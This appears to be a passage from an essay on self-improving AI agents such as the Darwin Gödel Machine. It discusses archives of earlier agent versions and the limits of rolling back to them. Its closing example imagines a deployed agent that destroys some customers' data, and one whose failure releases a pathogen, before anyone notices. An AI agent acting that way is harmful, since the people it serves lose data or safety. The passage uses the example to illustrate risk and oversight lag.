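Developers can also go back to a stored version that still has the trait. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which *Hyperagents* calls stepping stones. This archive resembles a seed bank, except that stored agents do not decay.

An archive helps only if it contains the trait and someone knows where to look. An archived agent's coding score would not show whether the agent had handled rare emergencies well. The Darwin Gödel Machine also discards some of the new agents it creates, so its archive may lack the trait. Restoring an old version could mean losing abilities that users now depend on. Developers might prefer to train the trait back into the current version, but they would need the old training examples as well as the old model.

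Recovery also takes time. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 jobs a day, destroys a customer's data in one job out of 10,000, and runs for four days before its developer notices and restores the previous version. By then about 20 customers have lost their data. If they have backups, the archive of previous versions has limited the damage to a few days, and the developer can add the failure to the next test. If the first failure releases a dangerous pathogen, restoring the previous version does not help the people already exposed.
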